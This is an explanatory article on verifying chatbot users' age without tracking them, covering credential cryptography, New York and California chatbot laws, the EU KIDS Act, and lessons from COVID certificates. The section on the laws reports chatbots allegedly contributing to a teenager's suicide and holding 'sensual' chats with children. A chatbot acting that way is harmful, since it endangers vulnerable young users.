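# Checking That Chatbot Users Are Adults Without Tracking Them: Age Credentials, Age Estimation and the Record of COVID Passes

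## How an age check works and who can learn what from it

Age assurance is any method of finding out whether a user is above or below a certain age. Shops and bars do it by looking at the customer or an ID card. Online services mostly asked users to type in a birth date or click a button, and didn't verify the answer. Governments in Europe, Australia and the United States now demand stronger checks for some services, including pornography sites and social media, and laws passed in 2026 push chatbot companies to find out which of their users are adults.

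A company can use the result of an age check to block minors or to give them a restricted version of the service. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) calls the second approach "safer defaults" and places chatbots mostly in that group. Users of services with safer defaults usually have an account already. If the age check adds a verified name to a chatbot account, it links that name to every conversation in the account.

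### Three kinds of age assurance

Age verification establishes age from an official record or document. For example, the user might photograph a passport, or log in to a bank that has their birth date on record and let the bank confirm it. The result is about as reliable as the document, though a photograph of a card is weaker evidence than the card itself. Liu and Scheffler (2026) point out in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* that the barcodes on many US states' driving licences carry no cryptographic signature from the issuing office. A company that receives a picture of such a licence has to look for signs of tampering and sometimes ask a human reviewer.

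Age estimation software judges a person's likely age from a physical trait, usually their face in a selfie or short video. Anyone with a camera can use it, but it is least useful for people close to the age limit, because a face looks much the same just before and just after an eighteenth birthday.

Age inference means guessing a user's age from their behaviour or account data, such as what they write or search for. OpenAI calls its version age prediction. Its attraction is that the user doesn't have to do anything, but it doesn't work for new users with no history. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* that it gives companies a reason to collect more data, since more data probably makes the guess better.

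The vocabulary for age checks is not settled. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), counts analysing behaviour as a form of estimation. It uses "inference" only for verified facts that imply an age, such as holding a credit card in a country where only adults can get one.

Estimation and inference produce a probability, which the service must turn into a yes or a no. False acceptance means treating a minor as an adult, and false rejection means treating an adult as a minor. If a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, a check that misclassifies 5 percent of each group admits 5,000 minors and turns away 45,000 adults. The company can demand a higher estimated age, which admits fewer minors but turns away more adults. If it doesn't want to lose those adults, it will offer them a fallback check, often a photograph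 of an identity card, which the face scan was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some of the error is random, because lighting and camera angle change the estimate. If tries are independent, a 16-year-old with a one-in-ten chance of passing each one has about a 41 percent chance of passing within five. A company can limit attempts, but Rescorla and colleagues note that it then has to keep track of the people who failed, many of whom are children.

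### One adult, one credential

A credential is a digitally signed statement about a person, held on a phone or paper. An issuer signs it, a holder keeps it and a verifier checks it. Suppose the holder is Maria, who is 34, and the verifier is a chatbot company.

Maria installs a wallet app, photographs her identity card and takes a selfie. The issuer, here the government office that made the card, checks these against its records and sends her phone a file. The file contains her name, address, date of birth, a line stating that she is over 18 and a digital signature.

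A digital signature is a long number that only the issuer could have computed for that exact file. The issuer has two keys, which are also long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it, together with the contents of the file, to compute the signature. It can safely publish the public key, because that key can't be used to make new signatures. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can run a calculation that succeeds only if the signature was made with the private key and the file hasn't changed since. If Maria's younger brother changes one digit of a birth date, the calculation fails.

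The issuer's signature lets the verifier check the file without contacting the issuer. But the signature doesn't hide the file's contents, and a copy of the file is as valid as the original. Credential systems need additional mechanisms to address both problems.

Selective disclosure means showing one fact from a credential while hiding the rest. Rescorla and colleagues describe how the standard behind mobile driving licences does this. The issuer attaches a random number to each fact and runs the pair through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short string and that nobody can practically reverse. It then signs the list of strings instead of the facts. To reveal one fact, the phone sends the signed list, the fact and its random number. The verifier repeats the hash and looks for the result in the list. Without the random number, a verifier could discover a hidden birth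 date by hashing all of the about 36,500 dates in a century and seeing which one matched. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), which became a proposed internet standard in November 2025, specifies a similar method for a data format common on the web.

Device binding ties the credential to Maria's phone. The phone stores its own private key in a chip from which she cannot extract it, and the issuer writes the matching public key into the credential. A copy on another phone fails because that phone lacks the private key.

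Some weeks later Maria opens the chatbot. The website requests only whether she is over 18, and her browser passes the request to the wallet. Her phone displays the request, and she approves it with a fingerprint or a PIN. The phone then sends the signed list, the "over 18" line with its random number, and a proof that the phone holds the device key. The company's server checks the signature and gives her the adult version.

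Most sites that check age today send the visitor to an age verification provider instead of using a wallet. The provider is a company that examines the visitor's selfie or identity card during the visit and reports the result to the site. It learns who the visitor is and which site they want to enter. The five largest providers covered over 70 percent of the United States market, according to research that Rescorla and colleagues cite. With a credential, the issuer checks the person's age once, beforehand, and in principle has no part in later visits to sites.

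In a simpler design, the phone checks the age itself and tells each site "adult" without an issuer's signature, so the site has to trust the phone. Lueks and colleagues still rank this design above the credential for most purposes. They argue that minors can get round all of these systems, so the one with the fewest side effects is preferable. They concede that it would give Apple and Google more power. Where criminal law forbids giving material to minors, they consider a credential the minimum.

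### Four ways an age check can leak

Surveillance through an age check can take four forms, and a system that prevents one may permit the others:

1. The chatbot company learns who the user is.
2. The issuer learns which services the user visits.
3. Verifiers and issuer combine their records.
4. Someone later uses the stored data for another purpose.

Hiding Maria's birth date does not by itself prevent any of these. Rescorla and colleagues give the example of a person who uses the same credential at an adult site and at an airport. With a chatbot in place of the adult site, the two verifiers receive the following:

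| Where Maria uses the credential | Fact she reveals | What goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Over 18 | Signature |
| Airport | Name | The same signature |

The company doesn't have Maria's name or birth date. But the company and the airport both have the same signature, a long number unique to her credential. If the airport shares its log, the company can look up the number and identify her.

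The company may not need the airport to learn her name, because it could ask for it along with her age, and she might tap "approve" without much thought. Selective disclosure lets a holder withhold a fact but does not stop a verifier from requesting it. *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials*, from the architecture group of the web standards body W3C, warns that putting government-issued credentials on the web has great potential for harm, partly because they make proof of legal identity so convenient to obtain. Apple makes verifiers register in advance and list the facts they will request, which restrains them but leaves Apple to decide who may verify at all.

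The issuer can learn about the visit through revocation, the cancelling of a credential before it expires. Credentials may be cancelled because a phone was stolen or an office made a mistake, so a careful verifier checks that they are still valid. If the chatbot company's server checks Maria's credential with the issuer, the issuer learns that she has just used the chatbot. Publishing a list of cancelled credentials for anyone to download avoids this check with the issuer, but each credential's position in the list becomes another identifier. *ShadowPath* (2026), a proposal for checking revocation without revealing that position, describes how services can link a user's visits when the same list and position appear twice.

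The common remedy for the repeated signature is to give Maria's phone a batch of credentials, each with a different signature and used only once. The chatbot company and the airport then have nothing to match. The issuer, however, knows that it sent both credentials to Maria. A government that issues identity cards and obtains the chatbot company's log could identify the user behind every entry. Batches also run out, and a phone that often requests more suggests to the issuer that its owner visits many age-restricted services.

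The batch does not provide full unlinkability, which means that nobody can recognise two uses of a credential as the same person's. Lueks and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Verifier unlinkability stops services from recognising a returning user by the credential, and issuer unlinkability stops the issuer from recognising where a credential is used. A batch provides the first, as long as the phone never reuses a credential, but not the second. Anonymous credentials provide both by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Cryptographers have had working designs for anonymous credentials since the early 2000s, but standards have come more slowly. According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), all but two of its credential documents were full web standards by May 2025, and one of the exceptions was the specification for BBS signatures,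 a scheme designed for unlinkable use.

Even perfect unlinkability limits only what the credential reveals. Maria may have paid for her chatbot account with a card in her own name. If the company adds "verified adult" to that account and keeps the record, someone can later demand it, steal it or find a new use for it. Lueks and colleagues also observe that no technical barrier confines such a system to checking age, so a government could use it to admit or exclude people by nationality or residence status.

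### Four tests

A check that leaks no data is still pointless if it stops nobody, so four tests apply to every system: whether it keeps minors out, whether it shuts adults out, whether people use it, and whether the data stays where the operator promised to keep it.

How well a check keeps minors out depends on its rate of false acceptance and on how easily minors can evade it. Maria's credential shows that an adult's phone took part in the check, but not that an adult was holding it. Her brother may know the PIN. Lueks and colleagues regard this as a weakness of any system that stores the result, because a minor needs an older helper only once, and stronger cryptography would not help much. Virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, also defeat many web-based checks. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no feasible system could stop every minor without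 also blocking large numbers of adults, so it makes more sense to ask how many minors get through and how much effort it takes them.

An age check can shut out adults by wrongly judging them to be underage, but also because they have no accepted proof of age. Rescorla and colleagues cite a 2023 survey which estimated that 9 percent of American adults had no valid driving licence. Adults under 30 were among the most likely to lack one. Face estimation also works worst for the youngest of them, so a service that asks for an identity card after a failed face scan may reject the same people at both steps. To use a digital credential, an adult also needs a suitable phone and a participating issuer. Rescorla and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Apple's wallet supported driving licences from 14 US states. An issuer can also switch off a person's credential for reasons unrelated to age.

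Opinion polls are a poor guide to whether people will use a system. Lueks and colleagues collect several. In one British poll, 78 percent of adults agreed that pornography sites should check ages, while in another only 37 percent would show proof of age for social media and 19 percent for a dating app. An Australian study found that people were most comfortable with tokens that confirm adulthood and reveal nothing else, and only 16 percent were comfortable with tracking of their online activity. Most respondents had never tried the systems they were asked about. The COVID-era passes and tracing apps are useful because whole populations had to decide whether to use them, and governments counted how many people did.

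The last test depends on what kind of promise the operator made. Rescorla and colleagues contrast technical controls, which prevent a party from obtaining data, with policy controls, which let the party have the data but restrict what it may do with it. A shop assistant who glances at customers' cards cannot remember every name, but if the assistant scans a card, the customer has to trust what the shop says about how it handles the scan. Policy promises also differ in their details. The privacy policy of Incode, an age verification provider, allows the company to disclose personal data to law enforcement when the law requires or merely permits it, whereas the policy of its competitor Yoti mentions only disclosures that the law requires.

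## The New York, California and proposed EU rules for chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations about suicide with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that those conversations led to his death. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* also mentions internal Meta documents that reportedly showed its chatbot having "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children. The two stories drew public attention to SB 243, which had been introduced in January 2025. It became California's first companion chatbot law and took effect in January 2026. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's bill, also cited Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Several states have sued OpenAI over harm to children.

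Many minors use chatbots for company or comfort, though the figures here do not measure whether this harms them. In a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month (reported in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). In a RAND study, 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

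SB 243 imposed special duties towards minors only when a company knew that a user was a minor, so a company that never asked users their age had fewer duties than one that did. The two state laws of 2026 close this gap in different ways.

### New York's S9051B

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It calls these systems AI companions, but the definition includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT. It exempts customer service bots, research and technical tools that cannot respond on other topics, and systems for a business's internal use.

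The law restricts twelve features:

1. suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions;
2. implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
3. presenting output as the chatbot's own opinions or emotional appeals;
4. flattery or sycophancy;
5. unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions;
6. using health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session;
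7. deceiving minors about the fact that the chatbot is a machine without feelings;
8. any other deceptive or companion-like feature that the attorney general adds by regulation;
9. promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help;
11. putting user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails;
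12. sexually explicit material, including child sexual abuse material.

A company may offer these features to a user in New York only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the company has used a permitted method to determine that. A covered minor is someone the company actually knows to be under 18, so the first condition alone would leave SB 243's gap open. Because the second condition closes that gap, a company breaks the law if it offers a restricted feature even to a 50-year-old whose age nobody has checked.

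The definition still matters when a check goes wrong. If a company uses a permitted face scan and a 16-year-old passes it, the company doesn't know that the user is a minor and, under the wording of the law, has probably done nothing illegal. The number of minors who get through therefore depends on which methods the state permits.

The attorney general can set those methods by regulation under this law or New York's earlier law on addictive social media feeds. Until such rules are in force, the company must choose a reasonable method that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. It may accept a user's own claim to be a minor, but not a claim to be an adult. It must also offer more than one method, including at least one that works without government ID or lets the user stay anonymous to the company.

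LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, says this last rule requires a method without government ID, but the law lets companies choose between the two conditions. That choice matters for credentials because many, like Maria's, start from an identity card. Her credential could qualify under the second condition, since it tells the company only that she is over 18. But no company has to accept it, and a company could offer only a face scan and an ID upload. If the face scan wrongly rejected Maria, she would have to upload her ID, and the company would learn her name.

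The company may use the information it collects only to determine a user's age, and must delete it "immediately after an attempt" to do so, except for information it needs to comply with other state or federal law. If the user presents a credential, the rule would cover its signature, which an issuer could otherwise match with its own records. But the company still receives the signature, so this protection depends on the company following the rule. The law also places no duty on issuers.

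The law doesn't address how deletion may conflict with the duty to guard against circumvention. A company can limit repeated face scans only if it keeps a record of failed ones. It could count attempts per account, but a teenager could open a new account, and the company could recognise the same face only if it had kept some record of it.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't define how to count violations. If a court counted each user as a separate violation, offering a restricted feature to 1,000 users without checking their ages could bring penalties of up to $25 million.

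A company can avoid age checks by removing all twelve features for everyone in New York. That would be hard for a companion app, because several of the features are what it sells. A general chatbot would lose much of its memory of the user and would have to avoid anything that sounds like an opinion. The boundaries are also vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) objected to an earlier version on similar grounds and predicted that it would effectively ban minors from useful tools. This vagueness makes age checks more attractive, because a company that knows a user is an adult doesn't have to work out what counts as flattery.

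### California's SB 1119

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the duties towards children start on 1 July. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The system must be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, but its maker need not have designed it for companionship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general chatbots.

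Section 21811 of the final text, which GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies either to determine each user's age or to apply the protections for children to all users. A company that determines ages can give adults an unrestricted chatbot, and can exclude children to avoid most of the law's other duties.

The first way to determine age is a signal from the user's device. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, the person who sets up an account on a phone or computer enters the user's age. The operating system or app store then sends each app the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). This is close to the unsigned phone signal that Lueks and colleagues prefer for most purposes. The chatbot company doesn't learn the user's name or birth date, and no issuer learns of the visit. But the signal is only as reliable as the age entered at setup.

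If the signal cannot establish a user's age, for instance because they opened the chatbot in a web browser, the company must use the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's draft rules under that law, as Eichen and Leong describe them, permit government ID, facial age estimation and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether the user is a minor, but they reject self-declaration. The rules were due to become final by the end of 2026. An age that a parent or teenager typed into a phone can therefore be enough in the app, while the same teenager has to pass a face scan or show a document on the website.

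SB 1119 permits credentials through these draft rules but doesn't require them. It gives companies little reason to adopt credentials for apps, because the free signal comes first. Unlike New York's law, SB 1119 doesn't itself require companies to delete age data, but leaves that to the laws it refers to.

The alternative to determining ages is more demanding than it sounds. The protections for children include these default settings:

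- the chatbot does not carry earlier conversations over into new ones;
- it sends no push notifications;
- one continuous session can last at most an hour;
- total chatting time is at most two hours a day.

A company that chooses to protect everyone must keep these settings for each user until it actually knows that the user is not a child. Even for users it knows are adults, such a company would have to take reasonable measures against simulated romantic interest, excessive praise, claims of consciousness and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It also could not sell their personal information or show them certain kinds of targeted advertising.

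A company could therefore comply on its website without checking anyone's age. In an app, it would still receive the age signal, because the Digital Age Assurance Act requires developers to request it. More likely, a company would start everyone on the protected settings and check only those adults who want memory or more time. A credential would suit this approach well, because adults who are content with the defaults would never have to show one. A California State Senate press release lists "mandatory age assurance" among the bill's requirements, but this is true only for companies that don't protect everyone.

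Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Unlike in New York, the law also lets children and their parents sue if a failure of certain safeguards caused actual harm. The largest companies must have independent audits starting in 2029.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, COM(2026) 681, on 17 September 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it, and Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026) described it as a proposal on 4 November. If they adopt it, it will apply directly in every member state.

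The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The Commission added more than 60 pages of guidelines in July 2025. But this general duty doesn't mention age verification, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification* found it still unclear whether platforms had to use it.

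The draft EU Kids Act takes most of its definitions from an existing EU law but adds two new ones, for "AI companions" and "general chatbots", according to *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* by the media lawyer Stephan Dreyer. Both kinds would have to follow design rules to protect everyone under 18, so a company could not escape them by arguing that its chatbot was never meant as a companion. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

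The age limits that dominated the news would apply to accounts on social networks and video platforms, not to chatbots. Children under 13 would not be allowed a social media account. Parents could open a restricted one for a 13- or 14-year-old, with up to an hour's use a day, and teenagers could open their own from 15. Platforms would have six months to find out which existing users are under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose owner's age they could not establish. They could skip the check if they were highly certain that the user was old enough, for example because the account was old or had a credit card attached. An adult with a long-standing account might therefore never need a credential.

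The proposed EU rules for chatbots appear to start from a position closer to New York's. Dreyer reports that all covered services would apply the design rules to all users by default. If the final law keeps that principle, a chatbot company could leave the protected version on for everyone and check nobody's age.

The EU draft gives credentials a larger role than either American law does. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) describes a tiered system of age checks that extends to AI services. Its long-term basis is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for official credentials. The separate EU age verification app can run on its own or as part of the wallet, according to *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (European Commission, 2026). The wallet's long-term role does not by itself rule out other methods, and companies will probably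 rely heavily on them until enough people have a wallet.

### France's under-15 ban

In July 2026, France became the first EU country to ban children under 15 from social media, with enforcement due to start in September, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (2026). The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French laws comply with the constitution, then struck the ban down.

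According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Council held that the ban restricted freedom of expression and communication in a way that was not appropriate, necessary or proportionate to its aim. It separately held that the legislature had failed to provide the safeguards needed to protect private life during age verification. Because the ban would necessarily have led to age checks, parliament could not prohibit the accounts and leave others to work out how to protect people's data.

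The first ground threatens the chatbot laws less, because they restrict features rather than barring minors from the whole service. The second applies to any law that makes age checks unavoidable in practice, even if its text never mentions them. The ruling does not bind American states or the EU legislature, but it is a useful standard of comparison. New York's law itself bans reuse and requires deletion, though it includes an exception and depends on a promise that users cannot verify. California's law relies on safeguards elsewhere.

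### Should the law require age checks?

Supporters of age checks argue that protections for minors do little if a minor can turn them off by lying. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* quotes James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, as saying that "no one under 18 should use unsafe AI companion chatbots" and reports his call for strong age assurance that protects privacy. A teenager in distress may also be the least likely to choose the restricted version. And if the law protects only users whom the company knows to be minors, the company has an incentive not to find out users' ages.

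A company cannot identify which users are minors without also checking the adults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, objects that these checks therefore burden everyone. Writing for the EFF, Schmon (2026) argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the European proposal would put online services behind age gates, spread intrusive verification and reduce all users' privacy.

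Supporters can reply that neither American law forces a company to check anyone's age, because the company can give all users the protected version. In April 2025, EFF answered a similar point about European laws that don't explicitly demand age verification. It treats such laws as "akin to mandates" because companies often have no other way to comply.

How well that answer fits chatbots depends on the product. No company has a good reason to encourage self-harm or secrecy in users of any age, so those restrictions need no age check. A homework helper could also do without flattery and simulated friendship, but a companion app needs them, so its makers will almost certainly check ages. General chatbots fall in between, but California's limit of two hours a day would make an account without an age check nearly useless to someone who works with ChatGPT all day. For the most popular services,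 EFF is probably right that the choice will amount to a mandate.

Supporters can also argue that a check need not be intrusive, since a credential can prove that someone is an adult without revealing anything else. Biometric Update's *Age assurance laws in EU prompt flurry of objections from rights groups* reports two objections to this from May 2025. One was that zero-knowledge proofs were too new to test on whole populations using data as sensitive as government ID. The other came from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, which warned that strict checks, such as biometric ones, would exclude many people. Both objections are to particular systems, and better technology or an alternative for people without a suitable document could partly answer them.

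Another objection is that governments should first enforce the laws they have. The Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe, a digital rights group, welcomed the focus on safer design in an expert report written for the Commission, but warned that the report's age limit of 13 could require verification on a large scale. It urged policymakers to enforce the Digital Services Act before writing new rules, according to MLex's *EU experts' child-access report criticized over age-verification risks* (2026). That would avoid new checks for a while, but the Act's general duty is much less precise about what a chatbot company must do than New York's list or California's default settings.

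The privacy objection would be much weaker if every user who needed an age check could choose an anonymous one, but neither New York nor California guarantees that choice. New York could do so by replacing the "either" and "or" in its rule on methods with a requirement to offer an anonymous method, though some adults would still lack the phone or document needed to use it.

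## The EU Digital COVID Certificate: adoption, forgery and expiry

The EU Digital COVID Certificate was a signed statement that its holder had been vaccinated against COVID-19, tested negative or recovered. EU countries issued it from the summer of 2021 until 2023. It was officially meant for travel within the EU, but many governments also required it at restaurants and events. Like an age credential, it had an issuer, a holder, a verifier and a signature. It lacked selective disclosure and device binding, so it shows how well a signature alone works when a whole population uses it.

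### How the certificate worked

Suppose that Maria, the holder in the earlier examples, gets a COVID-19 vaccination in Lisbon and then travels to Vienna.

1. The clinic enters her name, her date of birth, the vaccine, the number of doses and the date into Portugal's health system.
2. Portugal's issuing system copies these facts into a small file, adds a unique identifier for the certificate, and signs the file with one of the country's private keys.
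3. The system packs the file and the signature into a QR code, which Maria can keep on her phone or print.
4. Portugal sends the matching public key to a gateway that the European Commission runs. Every participating country downloads the list of all public keys and passes it on to its scanning apps.
5. In Vienna, a waiter scans Maria's QR code. The app finds Portugal's key in the list, checks the signature and applies Austria's rules, for example on how old a vaccination may be.
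6. If everything is in order, the app shows a green screen with Maria's name and date of birth, and the waiter compares these with her identity card.

The waiter's phone doesn't contact Portugal. Under the specification from the eHealth Network, a group of national health authorities, the phone checks the certificate using only that day's list of keys, generally offline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/953* (2021), the law behind the certificate, also prohibited any design in which a check notifies the issuer. This protection is stronger than a promise not to look at the data, because Portugal never receives any. But it depends on the scanning app, and Maria can't tell whether the waiter is using the official app or one that uploads every scan.

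The QR code was signed but not encrypted, and its format was public, so a scanner could read all of it. A vaccination certificate gave the holder's name and date of birth, the vaccine, the number of doses, and the date and place of vaccination. A test certificate gave the type, date and result of the test. Each certificate covered only one event, so it did not contain a full medical history, but the waiter's phone still received much more than the yes or no required for the check.

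The EU used legal rules to limit what happened to this data. The regulation banned transport companies and the authorities of the destination country from keeping what they read. Each country needed its own law to cover restaurants and workplaces, and that law had to comply with EU data protection rules. A restaurant that ignored those rules could have compiled a list of its guests and their vaccinations, and several restaurants could have combined their lists by name.

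The certificate had to show a name because nothing tied it to the holder's phone. Anyone could copy the QR code, so a verifier could only confirm that it belonged to the person showing it by comparing the name with an identity card. This works at a restaurant door if the waiter checks the card. A chatbot company would have to ask for a picture of the card, so an online age credential needs device binding instead, which ties the credential to the user's device.

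The EU also had no central database of vaccinations. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) describes this as an intentional choice that caused problems. People who had their first dose in one country and their second in another often received a certificate that left out the first, because the second country couldn't look it up. They had to bring proof of the earlier dose themselves. This matters less for age, since one document is enough to establish a date of birth.

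### Over two billion certificates

The European Commission published counts in its March 2022 report, its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)753* (2022) and its closing account, *Safe travel between European countries*.

| Count | Vaccination | Test | Recovery | Total | Countries and territories connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | 1.15 billion | 511 million | 55 million | 1.72 billion | 62 |
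| 31 October 2022 | 1.4 billion | 661 million | 96 million | 2.2 billion | 76 |
| Closing account | not given | not given | not given | over 2.3 billion | 78 |

These figures count the certificates that EU member states issued, not the people who used them. Every dose and every test produced a new certificate, so the final total is about five per EU resident. Countries could also issue vaccination certificates automatically, and some holders may never have shown theirs. Because the checks were offline, issuers had no record of how often people used their certificates.

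The certificate spread quickly because people needed it. If a member state let vaccinated residents skip a test or quarantine after a trip, it had to accept certificates from other member states on the same terms. From January 2022, EU governments also recommended that certificate holders in principle face no further tests or quarantine. Travellers without a certificate might have to take a test.

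Domestic rules added to the demand. Every member state that answered a November 2022 survey had used the certificate domestically, most often for events, cultural activities and restaurants. Fewer had required it for workplaces, schools or public transport. In March 2022, 17 member states still required it for travel and 18 used it domestically. By August, none required it for travel, and the five that still used it domestically did so only for health care facilities and nursing homes.

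The number of new certificates fell along with these requirements. Member states issued about 1.7 billion in the eight months to March 2022, about 500 million in the next eight, and roughly 100 million after that. Part of the fall reflects fewer vaccinations and tests.

The requirements also led more people to get vaccinated. A working paper from the think tank Bruegel, cited in the Commission's March 2022 report, estimated that the announcement of COVID certificates in summer 2021 raised vaccination by 13 percent of the population in France, 9.7 percent in Italy and 6.2 percent in Germany by the end of the year. A study in *The Lancet*, also cited in the report, found that vaccinations rose from 20 days before certificates became compulsory until up to 40 days after. Such estimates depend on what the researchers assume would have happened without certificates. But if they are even roughly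 right, millions of people got a vaccination they would otherwise have delayed or refused, so a requirement can make people obtain a credential.

Governments could also use the certificate's validity period as an incentive. In December 2021 the Commission set a 270-day limit on accepting a first course of vaccination for travel, to encourage people to get boosters, according to Healthcare IT News' *European Commission acts against fake EU Digital COVID certificates*. Maria's certificate could therefore stop working at the border even though its signature was valid and every fact in it was still true.

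Opponents of the certificate asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation because it tied free movement to vaccination and testing. The court dismissed the case as inadmissible. It held that the regulation itself did not require anyone to get vaccinated, take a test or hold a certificate, and that any such duty came from national law. This distinction made little practical difference to people who needed a certificate to eat in a restaurant in 2021.

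The paper version also helped. Certificates were free, and holders could choose paper, a phone or both. The QR code worked the same way on each, so people without a smartphone could use the system, although paper didn't help people if no issuer had a record of their vaccination. An age credential with device binding can't have a paper version, because paper has no chip to hold a private key.

The European Court of Auditors' *Facilitating travel during the pandemic* (2023) concluded that the certificate was effective and that the EU's other digital travel tools had a modest impact. The Brussels Times' *EU auditors* lists a digital form for passengers' contact details and a gateway linking national contact-tracing apps among these other tools. The Commission's backing was evidently not enough to get people or governments to use a tool.

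### New York's Excelsior Pass

New York State launched the Excelsior Pass in early 2021, before the EU certificate. It proved vaccination or a negative test with a QR code, which venues scanned from a phone or a printed copy. Deloitte's *Digital credentialing app Excelsior Pass helps New York state open for business* puts the number issued at more than 11 million. Deloitte worked on the app, but its figure isn't implausible for a state of about 20 million people. It exceeds the estimate of 10 million passes by 2024 in the state's contract with IBM. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's report on that contract, a state spokesman said 10 million was only the highest level for which the contract set a price.

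New Yorkers obtained the passes but apparently didn't use them much. The Associated Press (2023) reported that the app had rarely been used during its last two years and still cost at least $200,000 a month to maintain. The state shut it down on 28 July 2023. City & State's *Excelsior Pass is another vestige of New York’s COVID-19 era* (2023) gives several reasons for the failure. Some passes expired too early, others never appeared, and there were competing apps. New York City also changed its indoor dining rules within a year of the launch, and few places asked for proof after that. While the rules lasted, people could show their paper vaccination cards instead.

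According to StateScoop's *New York's $64M vaccine app is going away*, the state initially expected to spend about $2.5 million on the app but paid $36 million to IBM and $28 million to Deloitte and Boston Consulting Group, or almost six dollars for each pass issued. For comparison, Medical Xpress (2023) puts EU spending on all of its COVID travel tools at 71 million euros, although each member state also had to build its own issuing system.

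The difference in use came more from the rules than from the technology. People could use the EU certificate in dozens of countries, and for many months they needed it or a close equivalent to travel or eat out. The Excelsior Pass was a more convenient version of a card that most vaccinated people already had. Age credentials for chatbots may end up like the Excelsior Pass. The American laws let companies offer a face scan, and a user who can pass one in a few seconds has little reason to install a wallet, even if the wallet protects their privacy better.

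The Excelsior Pass also shows that good cryptography doesn't help if the wrong person can download a credential. Albert Fox Cahn, the founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and a critic of the app, told City & State that he broke into the account of a user who had agreed to the test in 11 minutes and could see all of her information.

### False certificates with valid signatures

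Someone can get a valid signature on a false certificate either by stealing the issuer's private key, which lets them sign anything, or by getting the real issuing system to sign false information. A scanner accepts the certificate in both cases, but the repairs are very different. The security blog Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it* explained the difference in October 2021, when nobody outside the investigation knew which had happened.

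Someone who steals a country's signing key can make an unlimited number of certificates with any name and date. The country has to withdraw the key, which also invalidates every genuine certificate signed with it. Official apps can fetch a replacement automatically, but people with a printed copy have to get a new one. If an intruder has gained access to the issuing system but not the key, the country can lock them out and then cancel the false certificates individually, if its records show which ones they are.

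The case that prompted the blog post began on 26 October 2021, when people found a QR code online for a certificate in the name of Adolf Hitler, born on 1 January 1900. Threatpost (2021) scanned it two days later with Italy's official app and got a green screen, and Germany's app accepted it too. A certificate for Mickey Mouse also worked. According to the news site Republika, a seller on a hacker forum was offering certificates for 300 euros and made the Hitler one for the Dutch broadcaster RTL to prove the offer was real. The seller could issue certificates only from France and Poland, but scanners everywhere in the EU would accept them.

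Early reports blamed a stolen key, and security experts warned that replacing it could affect up to 278 million people. The Commission then announced that no key had been compromised and that someone with valid credentials for the national IT systems, or someone misusing such credentials, had generated the certificates. Its report of March 2022 still found no reason to believe that any signing key had leaked. The Commission had an obvious interest in saying so, but its later reports support the claim. A thief with a national key could have forged certificates in large numbers until the country replaced the key, and those reports don't describe any forgery on that scale.

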